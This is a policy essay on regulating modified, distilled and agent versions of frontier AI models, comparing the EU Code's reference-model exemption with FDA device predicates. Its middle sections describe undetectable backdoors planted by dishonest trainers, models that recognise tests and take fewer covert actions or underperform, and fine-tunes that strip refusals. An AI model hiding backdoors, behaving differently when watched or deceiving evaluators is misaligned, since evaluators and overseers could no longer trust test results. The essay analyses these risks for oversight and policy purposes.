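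| Update the safety report on its most capable models every six months | If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified |
| Publish a summary of the safety report where this helps to reduce risk | If the model qualifies |

The developer must still identify the model's risks and explain to the AI Office in writing how the model meets the conditions. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

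Outside testing is the most important of these duties. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that evaluators are less likely to miss dangerous capabilities when they have good access, but that their access and time are usually limited. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that evaluators may soften their findings because they need the developer's goodwill to test its next model. The exemption therefore removes a useful but not very strong check.

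*Frontier AI Auditing* also notes that Meta and Chinese AI companies had not signed the Code by January 2026. These companies made many of the open-weight models that people fine-tune, and they have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

METR (2025) includes a section on similarly safe models in its sample safety framework for developers. No developer seems to have announced that it relies on a model's status as similarly safe, but this is weak evidence that the practice is rare, because a developer that relies on the status may not have to publish the report that would reveal it.

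### Would the test stop a fine-tune without refusals?

An outsider who fine-tunes a model rarely has duties under the AI Act, so the test usually won't come up for pair A (a chat model and a fine-tune that no longer refuses). But a company that does have those duties might want to exempt a fine-tune that retains all the original's knowledge and never refuses a request.

The first condition might not stop it. If the company had already considered that the original model could help a novice make a pathogen, the fine-tune makes that scenario more likely without adding a new one.

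The fine-tune would pass the second condition if the benchmarks measured only knowledge, which barely changed in the Safety Gap experiments. A benchmark that counted how many harmful requests the model answered would detect the difference, but the Code doesn't clearly require one.

The fine-tuned model should fail the third condition, which covers both propensities and safeguards. A company that removed the refusals on purpose knows about the difference. One that lost them by accident, as can happen after training on harmless data, may not. The AI Office could argue that this known danger gives a company reason to expect higher risk until it has checked. Requiring a refusal test on both models would be simpler. Cao and colleagues needed only 288 harmful requests to detect such losses, so the test would take little work.

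The Code makes a cruder comparison for theft. It doesn't require a developer to protect a model's weights if the model is less capable than one that anyone can download. This comparison ignores refusals, which makes sense here because a thief could remove them.

### Fifty years of comparing medical devices

Most medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate. According to the FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023), the two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the new device must not raise different safety questions and must be as safe and effective as the predicate.

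The weakness is that the predicate may never have passed a safety review. *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (Institute of Medicine, 2011) points out that every chain of comparisons began with devices sold before 1976, which nobody had systematically assessed. The report adds that a 1990 law let newer devices serve as predicates too, so a manufacturer could cite a device that had itself reached the market through such a comparison.

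The best-known failure is DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant. Congress had meant the highest-risk class of devices, which included such hips, to go through a stricter review with clinical data. The FDA hadn't finished moving that class to the stricter review, so in July 2008 it cleared the ASR XL by comparing it with earlier devices, without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, a 2013 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, traced the chain of comparisons back through 95 devices and more than five decades. About 13% of patients needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for hip replacements overall. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide in 2010.

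The Institute of Medicine concluded that the 510(k) route could not become a real safety review as long as it depended on equivalence to any earlier device, and recommended replacing it. This led to a sharp exchange with manufacturers, according to Cardiovascular Business' *IOM chair discusses 510(k) report*. The Institute complained that the available data couldn't show whether devices cleared this way were generally dangerous, but it saw no public-health crisis and thought that decades of use gave some confidence in the older devices.

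Later studies found that devices based on recalled predicates tend to be recalled more often. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined devices that had the most serious kind of recall between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 with identifiable predicates, 56 (44%) had a predicate with the same kind of recall. By comparison, *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* cites an estimate that about 4.3% of all devices cite a recalled predicate, though it may count recalls differently. The 2023 study also found that devices based on seriously recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a serious recall as matched devices without such predicates. Part of this difference may arise because some types of device are risky whichever predicate the manufacturer chooses.

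A distant link to a recalled device is much weaker evidence of risk than a direct one. *The Interconnected Ancestral Network of Hip Arthroplasty Device Approval* found that 32 of 51 recent hip devices traced back, directly or indirectly, to a device recalled for its design. But these ancestries can be large. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, for example, followed 77 meshes through 771 links. Although only 1.6% of all the hip devices had a design recall, a device with 60 randomly chosen ancestors would have about a 62% chance of having at least one recalled ancestor (1 − 0.984^60).

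In 2018, the FDA considered publicising devices that relied on predicates more than ten years old. It backed away after public comments, partly because an old implant may have a long safety record. Everhart, Sen and colleagues (2023) offer some support for that decision in *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, which found that devices citing older predicates were less likely to be recalled. Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 81% more likely than average to be recalled, as MedTech Dive reported.

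The FDA instead proposed that manufacturers choose predicates that:

- reached the market through well-established testing methods
- perform at least as safely and as well as expected
- have no unresolved safety problems from their design or use
- have had no design-related recall

This advice is still a draft, and would not be binding even if the FDA finalised it. RAPS (2025), a news service for regulatory specialists, reports that the manufacturer Abbott asked the agency to withdraw it. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists it as "under construction".

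A full review doesn't guarantee safety either. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes research on high-risk devices, many of which had serious recalls years after approval. The main studies before approval typically followed patients for only six to nine months, too short to reveal some problems. AI developers face the same difficulty, because users soon try things that no tester thought of.

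### Does the Code allow chains?

Comparing each new model only with the one before it is dangerous because small differences compound. If each model is allowed to be 2% riskier than the last, the twentieth new model could pass every comparison and still be about 49% riskier than the original (1.02^20 ≈ 1.49).

The Code largely prevents such chains, though it doesn't explicitly ban them. Unless a reference model predates the Code, its developer must have completed the full assessment of it. The developer of an excused model has skipped outside testing, which is part of that assessment. The Code elsewhere refers to the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, which suggests that this developer hasn't completed it, even if it did everything the Code required. On that reading, an excused model can't serve as a reference for another one.

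As an exception, models from before July 2025 can serve as references without a full assessment, like medical devices from before 1976. This problem should shrink with time, because a new model can't score materially higher than its reference, and few frontier developers want to release a model no better than one from early 2025.

The exception could still matter for small, cheap models. The FDA notes that old predicates suit implants better than software, since newer software may have better security features. AI is more like software here, because a safeguard that looked adequate in early 2025 may not withstand the tricks people have learned since.

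### How many clean trials are enough?

As with an agent's repeated steps, the chance that a model with failure rate p gives no harmful answers in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

A tester therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, or about 47,000 trials if the model fails once. Dombrowski and colleagues asked their models 1,111 dangerous questions, which is a lot for a safety test. Even if a model had refused every one, they could have concluded only that its failure rate was probably below 1 in 370.

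Comparing two models takes far more trials. If one fails once in 10,000 trials and the other twice, a tester would need roughly 235,000 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. This might be affordable for short chatbot answers, which software can grade, but it would be very expensive for agents that work for hours on each task.

These figures are also optimistic, because they assume the trials resemble real use. Thirty thousand rewordings of the same hundred requests are not 30,000 independent trials. Attackers also keep looking until they find a prompt that works, rather than choosing prompts at random. A model that fails on one prompt in a million could be very safe for ordinary users and still fail to stop someone who knows that prompt.

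### Differences that no test can find

Someone who trains a model can also deliberately hide a failure in it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could add a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that makes the model approve any application in which a few details have been changed in a secret way. It could then sell those changes to applicants.

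The researchers proved that such a backdoor can be impossible to find by testing. Their method uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model changes its answer when small details of the input form a valid signature. To see any difference from the original model, a tester without the key would have to forge a signature, which no practical amount of computing can do if the signature scheme is secure.

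This result applies to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), but only when the tester can't look inside it. Someone who read the model's code or weights might notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer. For these, even someone with the weights and the training data couldn't detect a backdoor. The dishonest trainer changes only the random numbers used to set up the model. This proof relies on further assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard.

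Neither result shows that anyone has put such a backdoor in a commercial chat model. Both require a dishonest trainer, so they don't apply to refusals that a developer loses by accident. The proofs are about classifiers, although Draguns and colleagues showed in 2024 that someone could build a similar mechanism into a language model's weights.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a more common kind of backdoor can't be hidden this well. The attacker creates it by adding training examples that teach the model to misbehave when the input contains a certain trigger. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the attacker's training and learn to recognise the trigger. Any trigger too hard for the defender to learn would also have been too hard for the model. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion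 parameters fit the theory.

This only helps a defender who already has examples of the trigger. Kaneko shows how to work out the rule behind known triggers, but not how to discover whether a model has any. So a fine-tune from an anonymous uploader could match another model's answers on every test and still have a backdoor. Deliberate backdoors are a much smaller worry than ordinary mistakes when both versions come from the same reputable developer.

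### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people.

Models can behave differently when they recognise a test. Later in 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when their written reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test. Anthropic reported a similar effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved more in some tests when researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to recognising them. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

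Models also mistake real systems for simulated ones, as Claude Mythos 5 did before attacking them in the 2026 break-ins. Making a test scenario more realistic may therefore improve or worsen behaviour, depending on the model.

Comparisons are unreliable even with a very large number of trials, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently. If a new version recognises tests more often than the old one, its score may improve while its behaviour in real use stays the same. The Code requires developers to reduce the risk that models deceive their evaluators, including by deliberately underperforming, but nobody can yet confirm that a test has avoided the problem entirely.

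### Comparing weights, records and answers

Someone with access to both models' weights can learn things that testing can't reveal, the easiest being whether one model derives from the other. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues developed a test for this that relies on the order of units in a neural network being arbitrary. If two models started from different random weights, their units should match no better in the original order than after a random reshuffle. If they match much better in the original order, the models almost certainly share an origin. The test correctly identified every related pair among 21 open-weight models.

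A shared origin is useful to know, but it doesn't mean equal risk. The models in pair A would match almost perfectly. To find out what changed, an evaluator can compare the numbers the models produce internally as they read the same text. Minder and colleagues found in 2025 that, after narrow fine-tuning, these differences reveal the subject of the new training data, even when the text is unrelated to it. An evaluator could therefore get a hint that a model had been trained on hacking, for example, without knowing to ask about hacking. But mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the clue.

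Records of a model's origin can save some of this work. A publisher can sign a model file, so that anyone who downloads it can check who released it and whether anyone has changed it since. Signing takes little effort and is reliable, but a signed model can still be dangerous. A quantised copy needs its own signature, because compression changes the file. Hugging Face lets uploaders state which model theirs is based on and how they changed it, but someone hiding a change can leave it out.

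A stronger record would prove how the developer trained the model. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss methods that let a trainer prove it followed an agreed procedure. These methods take considerably more computing than the training itself, and someone would also have to make sure the trainer hadn't tampered with the random numbers used in training, so the methods don't yet look practical for frontier models.

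When the weights are private, an evaluator can only compare answers. The statistical test that Gao, Liang and Guestrin used on hosted Llama models needed only about ten answers per prompt. But the prompts have to cover the behaviour that matters, so for pair A they must include some harmful requests.

This method could also work for closed models if a regulator recorded a model's answers during the safety assessment. The regulator could later send the same prompts to the public service and check whether the answers still matched. It would have to keep the prompts secret and disguise its account, or a dishonest company could route those requests to the version that had passed.

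### When does a new version need a new report?

The Code requires a developer to update its safety report when a change materially undermines its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. Examples include further training, new tools and more computing power for each answer. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish updating the report before releasing the new version. The developer has to judge which changes are material, much as California's SB 53 lets large developers decide what makes a model "substantially modified".

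OpenAI faced criticism over such a judgement in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, its usual safety report. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", so it would not get a separate system card. System cards were voluntary at the time. In May, OpenAI published some safety results for GPT-4.1 on a new website. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems work, argued that the model introduced no new ways for people to interact with it and was less intelligent than o3, which had a system card.

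Whether that argument works depends on the reference model, which the Code lets the developer choose. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, GPT-4.1 scored 54.6%, compared with 33.2% for GPT-4o and 69.1% for o3. Under the Code's benchmark condition, GPT-4.1 would fail against the older GPT-4o but could pass against o3. OpenAI released o3 two days after GPT-4.1, so outsiders couldn't have compared the two on GPT-4.1's launch day.

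Lower capability also doesn't rule out worse behaviour. Within two weeks of the launch, the AI safety researcher Owain Evans reported that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers more often than GPT-4o after fine-tuning on insecure code. SplxAI, a security company, ran about 1,000 simulated tests and found that GPT-4.1 strayed from its instructions and allowed misuse more often than GPT-4o. Both results were early, and SplxAI sells AI security testing. But they concern propensities, which the Code's third condition covers and a comparison of intelligence doesn't.

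GPT-4.1 went on sale three months before the Code came out. OpenAI could therefore use it as a safe reference model without putting it through the Code's full assessment, as long as there was no good reason to think its risks were unacceptable.

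## What should safety rules attach to?

No single trigger for safety rules would catch all four kinds of lookalike without burdening many harmless products. Lawmakers and researchers have suggested six main triggers besides training compute.

| What the rule attaches to | Lookalikes it would catch | Harmless products it would burden |
|---|---|---|
| Descent from a regulated model | Pair A (a chat model and a fine-tune that no longer refuses), and pair B (a teacher and its distilled student) if the regulator can trace the teacher | Compressed copies and ordinary fine-tunes |
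| Measured capability | Pair B, if the student is strong | Capable models with good safeguards |
| Use and access | Pair C (a chatbot and an agent on the same weights) and pair D (one model with two sets of safeguards) | Everyday agents with broad permissions |
| The company | Pair D, and pairs B and C when a large developer makes both products | Minor products of large developers |
| Hosts and cloud providers | Pair A, and pair B when the student is public | Hobbyists' models and compressed copies |
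| The original developer, before release | Pair A | Useful open-weight models that come out late or never |

### Inherited status

Under a descent rule, a modified or distilled model has the same legal status as its source unless its maker shows that it is safer. California's SB 1047 contained a version of this rule, as did New York's original RAISE Act, in a distillation clause that was later dropped. The best argument for the rule is that a model made cheaply from an expensive one can keep most of its abilities, so a regulator can learn more about the new model from its source than from the cost of the change.

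The duties that apply to a model should also apply to modified versions of it, but its test results should not. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) warns that a model's safety properties don't automatically transfer to models derived from it. Its checklist for developers includes testing a model again after distillation and comparing it with the original.

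The main objection is that there are too many models. Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 models on Hugging Face with at least 200 downloads each. If a tenth of them descended from regulated models, and an official spent one hour on each, the work would take about 50 staff-years, more than the EU's 36-person evaluation unit could do in a year.

The regulator would also need to know where each model came from. Longpre and colleagues hired annotators to record details such as a model's source, because the information on Hugging Face is often incomplete. Comparing weights can reveal an undeclared fine-tune, but usually not a model distilled from another, because the distilled model starts from different weights.

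For student models, regulators could instead add the teacher's compute to the total, which *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) supports. But the paper also favours leaving out open resources, so the total for a student of an open-weight teacher such as DeepSeek's R1 would presumably still be low.

### Capability and use

A capability rule would apply to a model based on what it can do, regardless of which model it was derived from. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have CAISI, the US testing body, define frontier models by the capabilities that matter for the risks in question. This could cover a small student model that nearly matches its teacher. It wouldn't separate the two models in pair A, because both contain the same knowledge.

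Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a rule could discourage testing if it gives developers new duties when they find a dangerous ability. A regulator could avoid this by making all large developers run the tests, whatever they expect to find.

A US agency might also struggle to keep the definition up to date. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, discusses the end of *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. An agency that stretched an old definition to cover a new kind of model could now be more likely to lose in court.

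A use rule would apply based on what people do with a model, which tools it has and who can access it. The case for such a rule is strongest for agents, because the products in pair C differ only in the software around the model. Duties could begin when an agent can spend money, run commands or use someone's login without a person approving each action. They could be as modest as keeping logs, limiting permissions and providing a way to stop the agent.

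*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) also recommends new tests of the affected parts whenever a developer materially changes a model's training, tools or agent abilities. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.3.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that use rules tend to spread. Their example is a Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI that affected decisions about jobs, loans and other services. A small business that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's software chose who saw the ad. They add that users can't detect or fix dangers that come from training, such as a tendency to deceive.

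The Texas example is a weaker objection to a rule based on permissions, because a business can tell whether its agent can make payments more easily than whether the agent has influenced a "decision". But such a rule would still produce false alarms, since an email assistant that never causes trouble may have the same permissions as a dangerous agent. The point about training is stronger, and means that use rules can't replace duties on the developer.

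### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would put the main duties on large AI developers. Their sample law covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They estimate that five to ten US firms produce frontier systems.

Advocates of company-based rules argue that companies change more slowly than models do. In 2024, OpenAI's small o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at programming, but it almost certainly took less compute to train than SB 1047's threshold. A company-based rule would have covered it because OpenAI made it.

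A company rule also avoids the question of when a changed model becomes a new one. The developer would report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in its models, whatever it called those models. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to add substantial risk. Under such a rule, when Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks, the legal question would have been how much risk the cut added, not whether Fable 5 had become a "substantially modified" model. The rule could also cover internal use, stolen secrets and sabotage by employees, which rules about individual models can miss.

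SB 53, which California passed a few months later, partly takes this approach, because its heavier duties depend on the company's revenue as well as the model's compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested that a mixed law could be a sensible intermediate step.

A company might split itself up to avoid a company rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat linked companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. A dangerous model from a company behind the frontier is a harder problem, and they admit they have no very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread widely. This is a serious gap now that open-weight models can match the hacking ability of closed models released only months earlier. A company rule would not cover most of pair A, or students and agents made by small firms.

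A safety rule's value also depends on the duties it imposes. ARI, an advocacy group, complains in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no US law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. It says that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years.

One proposal is to have an industry body like FINRA, which oversees US stockbrokers, write the detailed rules. An article in Lawfare describes a version in which the rules would legally bind all frontier developers, a government agency would supervise the body, and federal courts would hear appeals. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites FINRA as an example of regulation that keeps pace with its industry. Critics fear that developers would control such a body, or that it would stifle them. Even a body that worked well would have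 no power over an anonymous uploader who was not a member.

### Regulating hosts and cloud providers

US law controls binary options largely through registered exchanges. The closest equivalent for AI would be to place duties on the websites that host models and the companies that rent out computers to run them. Tse and colleagues argue that customer checks and monitoring have to move to these platforms once a developer has published a model's weights.

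Regulating hosts is attractive because there are far fewer of them than uploaders. Longpre and colleagues looked at downloads of new models on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025. Models from American developers accounted for about 16%, those from Chinese developers for 17%, and those from unaffiliated users and international or online groups for 58%. A law aimed at developers would struggle to reach many in the last group, but regulating Hugging Face would reach everything on its site.

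Hosts could require uploaders to name a model's source, and run a short refusal test on the most popular models. Only 2,875 models ranked among the 200 most downloaded in any week from June 2020 to August 2025, but they account for about half of all downloads. Testing the most popular models first would cover a lot of use with relatively few tests, although less popular models can also be dangerous.

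People can also get models from sources other than Hugging Face. Among the applications that 10a Labs linked to models without safeguards, 43% mentioned Ollama, a service for running models on one's own computer, while only 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. About 41% of the modified models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop, so there may be no cloud provider to check what their users do.

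Cloud duties would work better for the largest models. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight, far more than a laptop can hold in memory. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. They also warn that one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else.

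Some suppliers are ordinary businesses that a regulator could find. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned a version of a Mistral model that reportedly refuses only 2.2% of requests. Other people then posted 73 repackaged copies of it on Hugging Face. A rule for commercial sellers could reach Venice.ai, though probably not everyone who made the copies.

### Testing the worst case before release

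The original developer has the most control just before it publishes the weights. A rule could require the developer to make and test the most dangerous version of the model that an outsider could foreseeably create.

In 2025, before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI measured a maliciously modified version's knowledge of biological threats and hacking ability. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They criticise developers for testing how often the released version of a model refuses, because attackers can change that version. Their tests assumed an attacker with skilled staff and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

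| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Could an attacker remove the refusals? | Yes. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities |
| How did it compare with OpenAI's closed model o3 in biology? | One point better on one internal test and worse on the others, but about equal on average in outside tests |
| How did it compare with other open-weight models in biology? | Generally the most capable, often by a small margin |
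| How did it compare with o3 in hacking? | No better. Neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests. The group concluded that even the modified model did not reach "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI expects a model to significantly increase the risk of severe harm. OpenAI then released the weights.

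The comparison with other open-weight models probably exaggerates the risk that gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues didn't modify the rival models in the same way. But they had little specialised data and used fairly simple tools, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, which is a reason for outsiders to repeat such tests.

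Tse and colleagues now call worst-case tests a necessary step before an open-weight release. They would also set lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones, since the developer can't add a filter or block a user after release. If even the modified versions pose an acceptable risk, the developer can publish the weights. If the risk is tolerable only with extra protection, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages. If the model crosses a red line, the developer should withhold the weights.

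Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to security partners, then to more users, and finally as downloadable weights. But the framework gives no worst-case results for GLM-5.3, and the weights were already public when Anthropic tested the model without its safeguards.

A worst-case rule helps most with pair A, because it assumes that someone will remove the refusals. It also helps with pair C if the testers give the model good agent tools. But a test can't prevent harm unless a bad result stops or limits the release, which current US state laws don't require. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says it is still unclear how to estimate a worst case rigorously. A pass should therefore expire when attackers get much better methods or tools.

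### What supporters of open weights object to

Supporters of open weights argue that regulators should count only the risk a model adds to what people can already get. Tse and colleagues largely accept this. They say a model adds little risk if its abilities are already cheap and available elsewhere, and they want lighter tests for models well behind the frontier.

Wallace and colleagues, who used the same argument for gpt-oss, also identify its weakness. Each release might add only a little to the one before, but many small steps could make very dangerous abilities public. They recommend considering a model's absolute risk as well. But if equally dangerous weights are already available, blocking a second release may protect few people, so a limit on absolute risk is most useful before the first such model comes out.

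A second concern is that small firms can't afford a full study of biological and hacking risks for each fine-tune. They could afford a refusal test with a few hundred requests, particularly if the original developer or the host supplied the test.

Restricting open-weight models also sacrifices some safety benefits. Hospitals can run these models without sending patient records to another company, researchers can study their weights, and security teams can use them when a closed model's filters block their work. Attackers benefit too. They can remove the models' safeguards, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they may also use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

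The hardest objection to answer is that national rules have limited force abroad. California can't prevent a Chinese company from publishing weights, and strict rules in one country may push users towards less careful developers elsewhere. Hosts and commercial sellers give regulators some influence over foreign models, but people can move the files to other sites. Z.ai's part in writing the framework suggests that at least one Chinese developer sees a need for common practice. However, the framework is voluntary, and it doesn't settle who is responsible when someone modifies a model to cause harm.

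### Fixed rules or case-by-case judgement

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) offers some help in choosing between these approaches. A rule, such as a speed limit, is a law whose content is fixed before people act. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, gets its content afterwards. A rule usually takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work each time someone has to interpret it, so rules suit situations that come up often.

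Suppose a detailed rule costs €1 million to write and €1,000 to apply to each model, while a standard costs almost nothing to write but €20,000 to apply to each model. The rule becomes cheaper overall at about 53 models (1,000,000 ÷ 19,000). On these invented figures, a regulator should use the standard to judge a few dozen frontier models individually and apply the detailed rule to thousands of fine-tunes.

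The fixed rule could be about refusals instead of compute. It could forbid companies to sell a version of a regulated model if they have deliberately removed its refusals, or set a pass mark on a standard refusal test. Either would probably fit pair A better than the EU's one-third threshold does, although no fixed rule fits every case. For example, a refusal test could catch a harmless research model and miss a dangerous one whose maker had trained it to pass.

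Two features of AI complicate Kaplow's comparison. The technology changes quickly, so a rule may be out of date before it has been used enough to justify the work of writing it. And a court that applies a standard after an accident can't recall published weights. For open-weight models, someone needs to make the judgement before release, which is closer to how governments approve medicines.

### A function test for AI

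In *An FDA for Financial Innovation*, Posner and Weyl (2012) proposed this kind of approval for financial products. A firm would have to show a government agency that people were likely to use a new product more for hedging than for speculation. In uncertain cases, the agency could approve the product provisionally and later check how buyers had used it. Posner and Weyl wanted to revive the CFTC's old economic-purpose test in a more precise form.

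Their test doesn't neatly separate binary options from ordinary ones. They think the agency would probably have rejected ordinary share options when they were new, because a shareholder who wants less risk can simply sell the shares. But ESMA considered ordinary options useful for hedging, so two careful analyses of a product's function can reach opposite conclusions.

Posner and Weyl also explain why a contract's terms can't show whether it reduces or increases risk. A farmer who fixes the price of next year's crop reduces his risk, while two gamblers who sign the same contract increase theirs. Insurance law deals with this by requiring an "insurable interest", meaning the buyer must stand to lose if the insured event happens. Posner and Weyl would extend that condition to some financial products.

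An AI regulator could ask whether a change to a model mainly adds a useful ability or removes a protection. This test would distinguish a fine-tune for legal drafting from one that removes refusals, which a compute threshold can't do. The firm making the change could state its purpose and submit two comparisons with the original model, one on the intended task and one on harmful requests. If the drafting model had lost its refusals by accident, the firm could repair it and resubmit it.

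This test would wrongly reject some models, because a security researcher may need the same unrestricted model as a criminal. The regulator would then have to look at the user, as with the farmer and the gamblers. A hospital's security team has systems to defend, which is roughly the AI version of an insurable interest. Anthropic already does something similar when it vets customers for Mythos. Vetting stops working once the weights are public, since nobody can check each new user.

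Critics doubted that Posner and Weyl's agency would know enough to regulate well. Reason Foundation's *A Financial Products Agency is a Bad Idea* argues that regulators in 1998 would not have understood the risk building up in subprime mortgages. *FDA for Financial Innovation* (Cochrane, 2012) accepts that some financial products need regulation or even a ban, but says that Posner and Weyl overlooked the most dangerous ones. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty. It might well have approved OpenAI's hacking tests without expecting about 1,200 separate agents to start working together. Provisional approval would partly address this for hosted products, because a company can withdraw them.

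### Combining the rules

Several of these approaches work better together. A company rule can require large developers to run capability tests, which removes their incentive to avoid testing. It can also require them to run worst-case tests before publishing weights. Together, these duties would cover pair D, a large developer's own students and agents, and the foreseeable removal of refusals from its open-weight models.

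Worst-case results could also reduce the work for hosts and fine-tuners. If a model remains acceptably safe after a serious attempt to make it dangerous, hosts can ignore most fine-tunes and compressed copies of it until the pass expires. They could run refusal tests only on descendants of models that did badly or that came out before worst-case tests existed. Fine-tuners wouldn't all have to do a full assessment.

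Pair C needs a separate rule based on permissions, because a start-up's agent may run on a model whose developer knows nothing about the agent's tools. A ban on selling models whose refusals were deliberately removed, with an exception for vetted researchers, would add some protection against the risk in pair A.

Pair B is the hardest to cover. A capability test can identify a strong student once it is sold or made available on a major host. But if a small company distils a rival's model and uses the student only on its own computers, none of the six approaches is likely to reveal it.
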